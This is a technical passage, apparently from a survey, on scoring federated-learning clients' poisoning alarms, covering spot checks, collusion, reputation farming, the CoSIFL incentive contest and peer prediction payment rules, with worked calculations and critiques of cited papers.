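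Spot checks also have to be accurate. Walter and Irwig warn that, among medical observers, treating one, such as a senior clinician, as error-free biases the estimated error rates of the others. Suppose the server treats its own test as the truth, but the test catches only 90% of poisoned models and also flags 5% of clean ones. If attackers poison 5% of rounds, only 49% of the flagged models are poisoned. A client whose true h is 0.8 will then appear to have an h of about 0.44.

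Clients also change over time, so old evidence should count for less. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (Jia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) multiplies both counts by 0.95 before adding each new result. The total levels off at 20, so an estimate never becomes much more certain than 20 checks would make it. That system scores training, which produces a result in every round a client takes part in. Evidence about h comes only from poisoned rounds, so the server should discount the counts for h only when it has a new poisoned case to add. If it discounted them every round and attackers poisoned one round in 20, the estimate would rest on the equivalent of about one poisoned round.

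### When most clients do worse than chance

Without spot checks, two solutions always fit the reports equally well. Suppose attackers poison 5% of rounds and every client has h = 0.8 and f = 0.1. The same reports would be just as likely if attackers poisoned 95% of rounds and every client had h = 0.1 and f = 0.8, because this only swaps the labels "poisoned" and "clean".

Jaffe and colleagues choose between the two solutions by assuming that more than half of the reporters do better than chance. If six of ten clients consistently lie, this assumption selects the wrong solution, so the server reverses the honest clients' reports and accepts the liars' reports. But if attackers are known to poison fewer than half of all rounds, the server can rule out the wrong solution however many clients lie, provided that clients err independently and there is enough data. A few reliable spot checks would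 also identify the correct solution.

### Shared mistakes and colluders

The assumption that clients' errors are independent is harder to defend. Two hospitals with similar patients will tend to miss the same attacks, and BaFFLe's validators all compare the new model with the same earlier models. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (2015) shows strong dependencies between groups of classifiers in real data. Jia and colleagues gave their evaluators separate sets of test images and chose them from different regions, but still estimated a correlation of about 0.22 between the evaluators' errors.

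Ignoring such a correlation makes the server overconfident. An alarm from a client with h = 0.6 and f = 0.3 doubles the odds of poisoning. If p is 5% and five such clients raise alarms independently, the probability of poisoning rises to 63%. If the five have nearly identical data and always agree, their alarms provide only as much evidence as one, and the correct probability is about 10%. The estimates of h and f also become less accurate, because EM treats agreement between clients as evidence that they are accurate.

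One way to handle dependent errors is to extend the model. The 2015 method for dependent classifiers detects groups of classifiers with strongly correlated errors and accounts for the correlation. *A Deep Learning Approach to Unsupervised Ensemble Learning* (2016) calls conditional independence "often overly simplistic" and replaces the Dawid–Skene model with a neural network that can represent more complicated dependencies. Mild violations of the assumption may not matter much, since Jaffe and colleagues' original method gave competitive results on real data that didn't quite satisfy it.

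Colluders deliberately violate the independence assumption. In the six-round table, A and B got near-perfect scores because they agreed with each other. The reports would have been the same if A and B had agreed on a list of rounds in advance and only C had run the test.

More honest clients don't necessarily solve this. Suppose six honest clients have h = 0.8 and f = 0.1, and attackers poison 5% of rounds. Each honest client raises an alarm in 13.5% of rounds, mostly by mistake. Two colluders raise alarms at the same overall rate, but always together and in rounds they picked at random beforehand. There are now two ways to explain the reports:

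- The hidden truth is the actual poisoning, and the colluders are guessing.
- The hidden truth is the colluders' list, the colluders are perfect reporters, and the honest clients are guessing.

The second explanation fits better by about 0.2 units of log-likelihood per round on average, so over 1,000 rounds it is almost certain to have the higher likelihood. Poisoning is so rare that the honest clients' agreement about it affects the likelihood less than the two liars' constant agreement with each other. EM may still converge to the first explanation if it starts from the majority vote, but then the server is relying on EM to miss the best fit.

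Raykar and Yu developed an algorithm that removes useless reporters as it runs. In their experiments, it was at least as accurate as earlier methods and used far fewer annotators. It wouldn't remove these colluders, because their answers seem perfect and it only removes reporters whose answers seem random.

Jia and colleagues instead penalise participants whose votes are statistically correlated. But accurate reporters' votes are also correlated, because they respond to the same attacks. With p = 0.2, the reports of two independent clients with h = 0.9 and f = 0.05 have a correlation of 0.67. The server should look for correlation separately among poisoned cases and among clean cases, which requires knowing which cases are poisoned. Jia and colleagues also set the test's significance level at 1%. Testing all of the almost 500,000 pairs in a network of 1,000 participants would therefore flag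 about 5,000 innocent pairs by chance.

Spot checks are the most dependable defense against collusion because, unlike EM, they don't depend on what other clients report. On models the server already knows to be poisoned or clean, the two colluders would raise alarms on 13.5% of the poisoned ones and 13.5% of the clean ones, so their reports would get no weight.

### Building a record, then lying

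An attacker can report accurately until the server trusts it and then lie when it matters. Jia and colleagues call the equivalent attack on training "reputation farming" and acknowledge that they have not formally analyzed it.

Discounting old evidence limits how long a client with a good record can lie before its score falls. Suppose a client passes 200 checks in a row and then fails every one. If old evidence keeps its full weight, the client's score stays at or above 0.5 for the next 200 failures. With a discount factor of 0.95, the score drops below 0.5 after 14. *Dynamic Asynchronous Anti Poisoning Federated Deep Learning with Blockchain-Based Reputation-Aware Solutions* (Chen, Cui and colleagues, 2022) discounts old evidence much faster, giving the old score a weight of 0.3 and the latest result 0.7. Leaving aside a later rescaling step, a single complete failure cuts a perfect score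 to 0.3. But one perfect round brings it back to 0.79, so a client that lies occasionally recovers almost at once.

*FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) lowers scores faster than it raises them, which removes this advantage. The same rule also harshly penalizes honest clients that make occasional mistakes.

Even a fast response may be too slow, because Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed only one round to plant a backdoor. A trusted accomplice might therefore have to lie only once. The server can reduce the damage by capping the weight of any single report, but it then makes less use of its best reporters.

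An attacker with a bad record can also return under a new name, but even a hundred new identities gain it nothing at first if every new client's counts start at 1. Each new client's h and f are then both estimated at 0.5, so its reports have a weight of ln(0.5/0.5) = 0 in the vote until spot checks show that it reports accurately.

Jia and colleagues are less strict. They give new participants a reputation of 0.5 and some voting weight, but make them wait 100 cycles before taking part in the most important votes. In a test with 1,000 honest participants and 300 fake ones, the network's decisions about new models were correct 84.2% of the time, compared with 62.8% when each new identity had to solve a computational puzzle instead. Waiting periods suit hospitals and companies that stay for months, but they work poorly for phones that join a few rounds and never return, because most honest clients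 would leave before their reports counted.

### A good trainer need not be a good reporter

Little work in federated learning seems to estimate h and f for poisoning reports, even in 2025 and 2026. Some systems simply count the reports. In *FIDELIS* (2025), for example, clients vote on each update and accept it if more than half approve. Systems that keep a long-term record mostly use it to judge clients' training rather than their reports.

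An early example is Adaptive Federated Averaging (AFA), from *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging* (Muñoz-González, Co and Lupu, 2019). In each round, the server compares the direction of every client's model with that of the combined model and labels outliers as bad. It estimates how often each client sends good updates using a beta distribution, with the counts of good and bad updates both starting at 3, and gives more weight to clients that usually send good ones. It blocks a client once there is a 95% probability that fewer than half of its updates are good. The paper gives a minimum of five rounds for this, but by its formula five bad updates give a probability of only 94.5%, so blocking takes at least six.

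FLARE combines three scores. The first measures whether a client's update points the same way as its earlier ones, the second how far the update is from the others in the round, and the third how regularly the client takes part and how steady its response times are. An attacker that pushes in the same wrong direction from the start could score well on the first and third. Younesi and colleagues assume that fewer than half of clients are malicious and that nobody can forge an identity. *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026) bases reputation on how often a client's updates pass a filter for agreement with the consensus.

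None of these scores measures whether a client can recognise a poisoned model. In one AFA experiment, 30 of 100 clients trained on CIFAR-10 images with heavy random noise added. AFA blocked only 2.7% of the noisy clients, and the global model was as accurate as without them. These clients were good enough for training, but a client with badly degraded images would probably be a poor judge of someone else's model. Conversely, a small clinic with 200 carefully labelled scans may contribute little to training and still notice an attack that large hospitals miss.

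Several recent systems nevertheless use training scores to decide who gets to report. In Assumpcao and Villas's system, clients earn reputation by training in rounds that pass evaluation, and those with higher reputations are more likely to be chosen to evaluate the global model. Jia and colleagues weight votes on a new model by a reputation based on the quality of past updates. *PoCQ* gives more voting weight to participants whose own updates the others have accepted.

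This can reward the wrong clients, as one of PoCQ's experiments shows. Four of 20 participants used an attack called "a little is enough", which shifts the average honest update slightly while staying within the normal range. On non-IID data, the attackers' updates had an average cosine similarity of 0.69 to the typical direction, compared with 0.23 for honest ones. PoCQ rejected none of the attackers' updates, so their reputations and voting weight could only rise. The experiment gave the attackers a full view of the honest updates, which they wouldn't have in practice. PoCQ also limits dishonest voting by letting others recompute part of each vote, but a system without that safeguard would give its most skilful attackers the most weight in votes on which models to accept.

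Even without such an attack, a malicious client can gain voting weight by training honestly in every round and use that weight to approve an accomplice's poisoned model. To prevent this, the server has to keep two records for each client, one for the updates it sends and one for the hits and false alarms in its reports when the truth is known.

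## CoSIFL: a contest that pays for accurate alarms

None of the defences described so far pays clients for accurate reports. CoSIFL, by Xie and colleagues, adds a contest that divides a prize among the clients, and a client's share is meant to grow with the reliability of its alarms. Its security mechanism closely follows Siren's. Clients raise alarms, the server checks them with the same decision tree, and it bans and readmits clients in the same way.

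### The alarm rule

A CoSIFL client tolerates a global model that is up to a fraction C_c less accurate than its own, and raises an alarm if the gap is larger. The tolerance shrinks when the client's own accuracy is low. With C_c at 0.04, a client whose own model scores 90% tolerates a gap of 3.6 points, while a client at 50% tolerates only 2. On 100 test images, 2 points is two images, and chance can easily produce a gap that size, so false alarms are more likely early in training, when accuracy is low.

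Privacy noise can keep a client from reporting a large drop in the global model's accuracy. CoSIFL clients may add noise while they train, and in tests on CIFAR-10, three attacks that try to tell whether an example was in the training data did little better than guessing when there was enough noise. But the noise also degrades the client's own model, which the client compares with the global model. If the client's model is only 60% accurate, the client stays silent until the global model's accuracy falls below 57.6%, even if it was 80% a round earlier.

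### The server moves first

Xie and colleagues model the payments as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a decision and followers respond to it. The server leads by choosing the clients, the number of rounds T and the total reward R. Each client k then chooses its batch size B_k, the number of examples it uses in each training step. The server tries to minimise

cost = L + R + δ₁ · (number of malicious clients) + δ₂ · (false-alarm rate)

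L estimates the error that will remain in the model. Larger batches reduce it, while privacy noise and non-IID data increase it. The constants δ₁ and δ₂ weight the last two terms.

Those two terms are the only ones that involve alarms, and neither penalizes missed attacks. If every client stayed silent throughout, the false-alarm rate would be zero, and the server would detect no malicious clients because it investigates only after an alarm. The penalty would then be as low as possible, but the model would have no protection.

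The penalty also doesn't affect anyone's pay. The server doesn't deduct it from the client that raised the false alarm, and the equation that Xie and colleagues solve to find the best R contains neither δ₁ nor δ₂. Leaving them out is correct only if a larger reward doesn't change how many false alarms clients raise, an odd assumption for a scheme that pays for accurate alarms.

To choose the clients, the server works out who would take part if it invited everyone, and how large their batches would be. It then removes the slowest participant and recalculates. Each removal usually means less training data per round but allows more rounds in the same time. In 1,000 minutes, for example, the server can run 100 rounds if the slowest client needs ten minutes a round, or 200 if it removes that client and the next slowest needs five. The server picks the combination with the lowest cost. It doesn't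 check whether the remaining clients have the data to notice an attack.

### The contest

The economist Gordon Tullock introduced this type of contest in 1980 to model rent-seeking, such as lobbying for government favours. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes a general form in which each contestant pays for some effort x, which produces an output of a · xʳ. A contestant's chance of winning is their share of the total output. When r = 1, the contest works like a raffle, in which someone who holds 30 of the 100 tickets has a 30% chance of winning. Bitcoin mining is an example, with computing power in place of tickets.

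CoSIFL divides the prize in proportion to output instead of drawing a winner. It takes the idea from Hu and Gong (2020), in *Trading Data For Learning*, who paid federated clients according to how much privacy they gave up. In CoSIFL, client k's profit is

U_k = R · α_kγ_kB_k / Σⱼ αⱼγⱼBⱼ − s_kB_k

The first term is the client's share of the reward and the second is its cost, where s_k is the cost per training example. The factor γ_k is the reliability of the client's alarms, and α_k measures how typical its data are. α_k is 0.75 for a client whose data deviate from the average by half the maximum the server tolerates, and 0 for a client at the maximum, which therefore earns nothing. But a client with unusual data may be the only one that can notice an attack on a rare class.

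### Deriving the equilibrium

The calculation is easier with weighted effort, y_k = α_kγ_kB_k. Let Y be the total weighted effort across all clients, and let c_k = s_k/(α_kγ_k) be what one unit of it costs client k. The client's profit is then R · y_k/Y − c_k · y_k.

A little more effort increases the client's payment at the rate R(Y − y_k)/Y² and its cost at the rate c_k. The client stops adding effort when the two are equal, which gives

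y_k/Y = 1 − c_kY/R

The shares of the n active clients must add up to 1, so n − (Y/R) · Σcⱼ = 1, and therefore Y = (n − 1)R/Σcⱼ. Substituting this into the previous line gives client k's share of the reward:

p_k = 1 − (n − 1)c_k / Σcⱼ

Client k's profit is p_k(R − c_kY). Since c_kY = R(1 − p_k), this equals R · p_k². No client can increase its profit by changing only its own batch size, so these batch sizes form a Nash equilibrium.

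Some clients do better by staying out of the contest. To find the active ones, Hu and Gong sort clients by cost, start with the two lowest-cost clients, and add the next as long as its share would be positive. With three clients, the highest-cost client drops out if its cost is at least the sum of the other two costs (Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden, 2026, *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation*).

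### What a better γ is worth

Suppose R = 1,000, three clients have α = s = 1, and two of them have γ = 0.9. The table shows what happens as the third client's γ changes.

| Third client's γ | Its payment | Its training cost | Its profit | Profit of each other client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 250 |
| 0.6 | 143 | 122 | 20 | 184 |
| 0.75 | 250 | 188 | 63 | 141 |
| 0.9 | 333 | 222 | 111 | 111 |

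At 0.45, the third client's cost is 1/0.45 = 2.22, which equals the sum of the other two clients' costs, so it drops out. Going from 0.6 to 0.9 would raise its profit by 91. The client would therefore have a good reason to test models more carefully if doing so achieved that increase and the extra testing cost less than 91.

The last column, however, shows that when the third client becomes more reliable, each of the others loses 73. Clients therefore benefit if a rival's γ falls, and a dishonest client might try to make a rival's correct alarms look false.

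The γ a client needs to earn anything also rises as more clients take part. Suppose 20 clients with γ = 0.9 are already active. A new client with the same α and s then needs a γ above about 0.855 to earn anything. In the earlier example of spot checks, ten checks on poisoned models could only narrow a client's hit rate to between 0.48 and 0.94. With estimates that rough, who takes part would depend largely on luck.

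Profits also shrink as more clients join, because n equal clients sharing a total reward R each make a profit of R/n². With 20 clients and a reward of 1,000, each receives 50, spends 47.50 on training and keeps 2.50.

### Where γ comes from

Xie and colleagues describe γ as the accuracy of a client's alarms but give no procedure for estimating it. Their client algorithm takes γ as an input, along with the client's costs and privacy budget. Neither the client's algorithm nor the server's updates γ after a correct or false alarm.

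If clients stated their own γ, they would exaggerate. In the example, a client with a true γ of 0.6 that claimed to be perfect would increase its profit from 20 to 144. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) similarly argues that when incentive schemes rely on clients' own statements about their data, accuracy or costs, clients profit most by reporting the best possible values without doing the work.

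The server could instead estimate γ from spot checks or with the Dawid–Skene model. Xie and colleagues list four choices for each client: whether to participate, how much data to use, how much noise to add, and when to raise an alarm. Even with a perfect estimate of γ, the equilibrium covers only the first two, because the client solves only for a batch size, with zero meaning that it stays out. The client's equation also leaves out the effort of testing a model, and more careful testing doesn't improve γ. The server can therefore use the result to predict how much a client with a given γ will train, but the result doesn't show that the client will run the test or report honestly.

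### Good reports alone earn nothing

Because γ multiplies the batch size, a client that does no training is paid nothing, however accurate its alarms are. Suppose a small clinic has a perfect γ of 1, but each training example costs it 2.3 instead of 1. Its c is 2.3, which exceeds the combined c of 2.22 for two rivals with γ = 0.9 and s = 1, so its best batch size is zero. Under the client algorithm, it then leaves the round without sending its alarm, so the contest loses its most accurate reporter because of that client's high computing costs.

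Low computing costs can also make up for inaccurate reports. A client with γ = 0.5 and s = 0.5 has c = 1, lower than the 1.11 of the two accurate clients. It earns 144, while they earn 96 each.

### Silent clients and colluders

The obvious choice for γ, the share of a client's reports that are correct, favours silence when attacks are rare. In the earlier example, this share is 0.895 for the careful client (h = 0.8, f = 0.1) and 0.95 for the silent one. In a contest between two careful clients and a silent one, the silent one would earn 129 and the careful ones 103 each, out of which they would also have to pay for their tests.

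Using h − f instead would set the silent client's γ to zero. It would then earn nothing even for honest training, and the server would lose its data. A compromise is to average the client's accuracy on poisoned models with its accuracy on clean ones:

γ = (h + 1 − f) / 2

This gives 0.85 to the careful clients and 0.5 to the silent one. The careful clients would earn 211 each and the silent one about 7, so testing would pay well and the silent client would still have a small reason to train.

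Colluders could get around this. If the server estimates γ from how well clients' reports agree, colluders can raise each other's scores, as they can under the Dawid–Skene model. If the server instead estimates γ by checking reports against the truth, an attacker can tell an accomplice which rounds it will poison. The accomplice then achieves h = 1 and f = 0 without testing anything. Competing against two careful clients with γ = 0.85, the accomplice would earn 163 and the careful clients 89 each. The server may ban the attacker, but each caught attack improves the accomplice's record.

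Colluders can also share their winnings to push an honest client out. Díaz-García and colleagues study a coordinator that divides a prize among its own players to win the largest possible share from outsiders. Suppose two colluders have costs c of 1 and 4 and an honest client has 4.5. The honest client normally stays in, because 4.5 is less than 5, the sum of the colluders' costs. But suppose the cheaper colluder gives up a quarter of its winnings to raise the other's by half. The second colluder then gains more from each unit of effort, so it trains more, and the honest client drops out. The colluders' combined profit falls from 648 to 500, but an attacker might willingly accept that loss to remove an honest trainer and its alarms.

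### What the experiments tested

Xie and colleagues ran CoSIFL on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 10 and 50 clients. They defined three levels of data quality:

| Data quality | Malicious clients | Data |
|---|---|---|
| High | 10% | IID |
| Medium | 40% | Non-IID (degree 0.4) |
| Low | 80% | Non-IID (degree 0.8) |

The attacks were sign flipping, label flipping, an attack meant to push the model away from its normal direction, and a targeted attack on chosen examples. CoSIFL did best against the first three at every level. Siren+ and FLTrust came fairly close, while Krum and the median failed completely when data quality was low. Only CoSIFL and Siren+ withstood the targeted attack, and CoSIFL did better than Siren+ when data quality was low. The share of attackers rose together with the differences between clients' data, so the results can't show which of the two caused the other defences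 to fail.

In another test, ten clients trained without a defence for the first ten rounds while 10% of them flipped the signs of their updates. CoSIFL's accuracy recovered quickly once the server turned the defence on, and reached about 90% by round 50. Siren+ recovered more slowly. Multi-Krum, which keeps several updates instead of one, recovered partly, and the other methods didn't recover.

The CoSIFL paper attributes the system's lead over Siren+ to its incentives. This is doubtful because the clients were programs that followed instructions and were not motivated by money. The incentive formula may have changed their batch sizes, and the two systems may have differed in their alarm rules and in which clients the server selected. Any of these could explain the lead. None of the experiments varied γ, paid some clients for accurate alarms and others not, or let a client misreport for profit.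 They are therefore evidence that CoSIFL as a whole resists poisoning, but not that paying for alarms makes them more accurate.

The theoretical analysis doesn't fill this gap. It assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious, although the experiments go up to 80%, and that the alarm checks remove every malicious update. It also assumes a strongly convex loss (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), which neural networks don't have. Even under these assumptions, the bound is weak because it includes the starting model's squared distance from the best model multiplied by 1/e, about 0.37, however long training lasts. Xie and colleagues describe this term as shrinking exponentially with the number of rounds, but it is constant in their formula.

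### The cost figures

CoSIFL's mean cost to the server falls from 35,000 with 10 clients to 3,509 with 100. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the better choice of clients that a larger pool gives the server. But multiplying the mean by the number of clients gives about 350,000 in both cases, which suggests that the mean falls simply because a nearly constant total is divided among more clients. The table includes one of the rival schemes, which ignores differences in data quality and privacy noise.

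| Clients | CoSIFL, mean cost | CoSIFL, mean × clients | Rival, mean cost | Rival, mean × clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35,000 | 350,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| 30 | 11,676 | 350,280 | 35,003 | 1,050,090 |
| 50 | 7,008 | 350,400 | 30,450 | 1,522,500 |
| 80 | 4,383 | 350,640 | 22,076 | 1,766,080 |
| 100 | 3,509 | 350,900 | 20,310 | 2,031,000 |

CoSIFL's reported cost times the number of clients hardly changes, so the researchers probably divided a nearly constant total by the number of clients. If so, CoSIFL's total cost didn't fall, while the rival's quadrupled.

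The paper also understates CoSIFL's savings. It says the rival costs up to 82.72% more than CoSIFL, but that figure is the saving from switching to CoSIFL. With 100 clients, the rival costs 5.8 times as much. The saving can't be credited to reliable alarms, though, because the paper doesn't compare CoSIFL with a version that differs only in ignoring γ.

### Paying for good updates instead

A server that has test data can pay clients for their updates without using reports. In *A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning* (Commey, Sarpong and colleagues, 2025), the server tests each client's updated model on 200 private examples. If the loss is below 2.5, the server pays the client 10 and includes the model in the average. Otherwise it pays nothing and discards the model. Taking part costs each client 2.

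An honest client whose model always passes makes a profit of 8 per round, and an attacker whose model always fails loses 2. If a model passes with probability q, the expected profit is 10q − 2, so any client, honest or malicious, gains on average if more than 20% of its models pass and loses if fewer do. The game is "Bayesian" because the server knows what share of the clients is malicious but not which ones.

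Commey and colleagues tested this with 100 clients, non-IID data and attackers that shifted every label by one, so that a 3 became a 4. The table shows the final accuracy in percent.

| Dataset and malicious share | Plain averaging | Krum | Payment for good updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30% | 95.3 | 85.3 | 97.0 |
| MNIST, 40% | 87.1 | 87.2 | 97.0 |
| MNIST, 50% | 43.5 | 81.6 | 96.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30% | 80.7 | 73.7 | 81.9 |
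| Fashion-MNIST, 40% | 78.6 | 69.0 | 80.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 50% | 35.4 | 0.3 | 80.7 |

The server clearly filtered out these attackers. (Krum's 0.3% is far below the 10% expected from guessing, so Krum probably selected an attacker's model, which had learned the shifted labels.) Honest clients earned an average of 7.56 to 7.79 per round, which implies that 2% to 4% of their models failed the test.

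But the filter produced this result, and the payments may have had no effect, because the simulated attackers kept poisoning regardless of what they earned. The paper's profit totals for the whole run are also odd, because each equals an honest client's average profit multiplied by all 100 clients and 40 rounds, even when half the clients were malicious and supposedly earned nothing.

The limit of 2.5 is also lenient. A model that gives each of ten classes a 10% probability has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30, so it passes even though it has learned nothing. A harmful model that gives the correct class a probability of 9% and a wrong class 80% misclassifies every image, but it also passes, with a loss of −ln 0.09, or about 2.41. The attackers' models in the experiment presumably failed because they gave wrong classes even higher probabilities.

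The economic argument has two further gaps. First, it counts only the server's payments, although an attacker usually wants something else, such as a working backdoor. A backdoored model that does well on ordinary images passes the test, so the attacker collects the same 8 as an honest client and gets its backdoor as well. Commey and colleagues leave backdoors to future work. Second, the argument assumes that every client pays the cost of training. Once the global model is good enough, a client can skip training, return that model unchanged, pass the test and keep nearly all of the 10. The reporter that always says "clean" poses the same problem.

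### Paying for the report itself

Paying for updates rather than reports has a major advantage, because the server can test updates as soon as they arrive. But it gives clients no reason to look for attacks that the server's test misses. With only 200 examples, the server could miss damage to a rare class, as in Siren. It would then pay the attacker in full and pay nothing to a client that reported the damage.

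CoSIFL's payment formula includes reports but ties them to training. *MURIM* (Madabushi, Wasif and Cho, 2025) adds the parts of the payment together instead of multiplying them. Each client receives one amount for its contribution to training, one for speed and one for reliability, which means keeping to the agreed level of privacy noise and being as fast as its stated computing power implies. Reliability doesn't cover alarms, but the same structure could include a separate payment for them. The clinic with expensive computing could then earn money by reporting alone.

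Suppose the server pays 100 for each correct alarm, charges 10 for each false one and pays nothing for silence. With attacks in 5% of rounds, the careful client earns an average of 4 per round from correct alarms and loses 0.95 on false ones, a net gain of 3.05. A client that always raises an alarm loses an average of 4.50 per round, and one that stays silent earns nothing. Testing is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than 3.05 per round.

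An attacker's accomplice would still collect 100 for every attack it knew about in advance. The server would also have to find out which alarms were correct. If it relied on its own test data, it would fine clients for reporting attacks that only they could see.

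## Peer prediction: paying for reports when the truth is unknown

Paying for reports is easiest when the server eventually learns the truth, for instance because it poisoned the model itself as a spot check. The client can then report a probability instead of a bare yes or no, and the server can pay by the quadratic scoring rule, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts:

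payment = 1 − (x − q)²

Here q is the client's reported probability that the model is poisoned, and x is 1 if it was and 0 if it wasn't. Suppose attackers poison 20% of rounds and a client has h = 0.8 and f = 0.1. When its test finds something wrong, the probability of poisoning is p = 0.16/(0.16 + 0.08), or two thirds. If the client reports q, it can expect

1 − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

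Only the last term depends on q, and it is zero when q = p. Honestly reporting two thirds earns 0.778, reporting 90% earns 0.723, and claiming certainty earns 0.667. Without the square, if the server paid q for a poisoned model and 1 − q for a clean one, honesty would earn 0.556 and claiming certainty 0.667, so clients would exaggerate.

The rule also rewards testing. A lazy client that reports 20% in every round earns 0.84 on average, while one that tests and reports honestly earns 0.909. When attackers poison only 5% of rounds, the client that tests still earns slightly more (0.962 against 0.953), whereas paying for correct yes-or-no reports would favour the lazy client.

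### Why paying for agreement rewards silence

In most rounds the server never learns whether the model was poisoned, so it compares a client's report with another client's instead. Under "output agreement", the server pays two clients 1 each if they send the same report. The ESP game, which got strangers to label images, worked this way. With 20% of rounds poisoned, two honest clients agree 68% of the time on poisoned models and 82% of the time on clean ones, so each earns 0.792 on average. But if every client stays silent, they always agree, and each earns 1 without testing the model.

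When poisoning is rarer, a client whose test finds something wrong earns more by staying silent, even if everyone else is honest. Suppose attackers poison 5% of rounds. The client then puts the probability of poisoning at 30%, so the chance that its peer also raises an alarm is only about 31%. With these values of h and f, plain agreement gives a client a reason to raise an honest alarm only if attackers poison more than one round in seven.

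Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser dealt with this in the 2005 paper that introduced peer prediction. The server turns each client's report into a forecast of a peer's report and pays for it by a scoring rule. If 20% of rounds are poisoned, an alarm counts as a 57% forecast that the peer will also raise one, and silence counts as a 14% forecast. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, meaning that no client gains by lying while the others tell the truth. However, *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) points out that the server has to know beforehand how clients' reports are correlated. Clients also still earn more if they all stay silent than if they all report honestly (0.98 against 0.85 under the quadratic rule).

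It is unclear whether people would settle on silence. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) cites several experiments in which participants reported truthfully and one in which they colluded on uninformative answers.

### Subtracting the agreement that chance would produce

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, found a way to make silence worthless. They had crowdsourcing and peer grading in mind, where each person judges many similar items. Applied to poisoning reports, the simplest version of their payment has two parts:

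1. The server pairs a client with a random peer and pays 1 if they sent the same report on the same round.
2. It then takes the client's report on a second round and the peer's report on a third, and subtracts 1 if those two are the same.

The subtraction removes the agreement that would occur even if neither client had looked at the model. With 20% of rounds poisoned, an honest client raises alarms in 24% of rounds, so two honest clients' reports on different rounds match with probability 0.24² + 0.76² = 0.635. Each therefore earns 0.792 − 0.635 = 0.157 on average. A client that always stays silent matches an honest peer 76% of the time, whether their reports are on the same round or different rounds, so it earns 0 on average, as does a client that raises alarms at random, however often it raises them.

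For any two clients whose errors are independent given the truth, the expected payment is

2 · p(1 − p) · (h₁ − f₁) · (h₂ − f₂)

where p is now the share of poisoned rounds. This is twice the covariance that Jaffe and colleagues use to estimate reliability. (One line of Dasgupta and Ghosh's proof leaves out the 2, which is harmless because the server can multiply all payments by any constant.) A client's pay is thus proportional to its own h − f. If it tests more thoroughly and raises its hit rate from 0.8 to 0.9, its pay rises from 0.157 to 0.179. If testing a model costs the client 1, the server has to multiply the payments by at least 6.4 to make testing worthwhile.

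Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that testing carefully and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays anyone more. In one other equilibrium, which pays the same, everyone tests carefully and then reports the opposite of what they found. They consider this unnatural and risky, since a client that inverts its reports loses 0.157 per round against an honest peer. Their proofs assume that clients can't tell one task from another in advance, that everyone does better than a coin toss, and that nobody knows who their peer is.

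### Reports with more than two answers

The method can fail when clients have more than two possible answers. Suppose they can call a model clean, odd or poisoned, and that two honest clients' answers coincide with these probabilities:

| | Clean | Odd | Poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Odd | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Poisoned | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Honest clients earn 0.206 each. But when one client finds a model odd, the other is more likely than usual to find it poisoned, so if both report every odd model as poisoned, they earn 0.275. Their reports then no longer let the server distinguish odd models from poisoned ones.

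Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, solve this with a method called correlated agreement. For each pair of answers i and j, they calculate

Δ(i, j) = P(i and j) − P(i) · P(j)

and count the pair as a match whenever Δ is positive. Here "odd" and "poisoned" have a Δ of 0.06 − 0.18 × 0.14 = 0.035, so they match. Honest clients now earn 0.275 as well and have no reason to merge the two answers.

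This problem is common in practice. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 grades that students in online courses gave one another on 104 questions. The original method requires that each answer make every different answer less likely. This condition held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more.

Under correlated agreement, no combination of strategies earns more than honest reporting, and a client that ignores the model earns strictly less. The server needs to know only the signs of the Δ values. It can estimate them from the reports, but the guarantee is then approximate and takes many rounds. For plain alarms, correlated agreement is identical to Dasgupta and Ghosh's method.

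### Kong's determinant mechanism

*Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) removed the need to know or estimate anything about the correlations. The server splits the rounds into two groups and, for each group, counts how often two clients gave each combination of reports. Suppose in five rounds, clients A and B both raised an alarm once, both were silent three times, and A alone raised an alarm once. The determinant of this two-by-two table is 1 × 3 − 1 × 0 = 3. In another five rounds, both raised an alarm once and both were silent four times, so the determinant is 1 × 4 − 0 × 0 = 4. The server pays each client the product of the two determinants, 12, multiplied by a constant.

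If A had always stayed silent, one row of each table would be all zeros, so both determinants and the payment would be zero. If A and B tended to disagree, both determinants would usually be negative and their product still positive, so an honest client wouldn't lose money for having a peer that tends to report the opposite.

The method needs at least twice as many rounds as there are possible answers, so four for yes-or-no reports. It also has a stronger guarantee, since honesty maximises a client's expected payment whatever the others do. If at least one peer with relevant information is honest, honesty pays strictly more than any strategy except consistently relabelling the answers. Kong assumes that no round is expected in advance to differ from the others, that each client uses the same strategy throughout, and that clients don't communicate.

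| Method | What the server must know | Rounds needed | Guarantee for honest reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | Nothing | 1 | None, and universal silence pays most |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | That honest reports are positively correlated | 3 | An equilibrium that no other outpays |
| Correlated agreement | Which pairs of answers are positively correlated | 3 | An equilibrium that no joint strategy outpays |
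| Kong | Nothing | 4 for yes-or-no reports | The best reply to any strategies of the others |

Kong also proves that, when at least three clients have relevant information and err independently given the truth, clients whose reports track the truth more closely have higher expected payments. The payments could therefore also measure reliability, alongside the statistical estimates of h and f.

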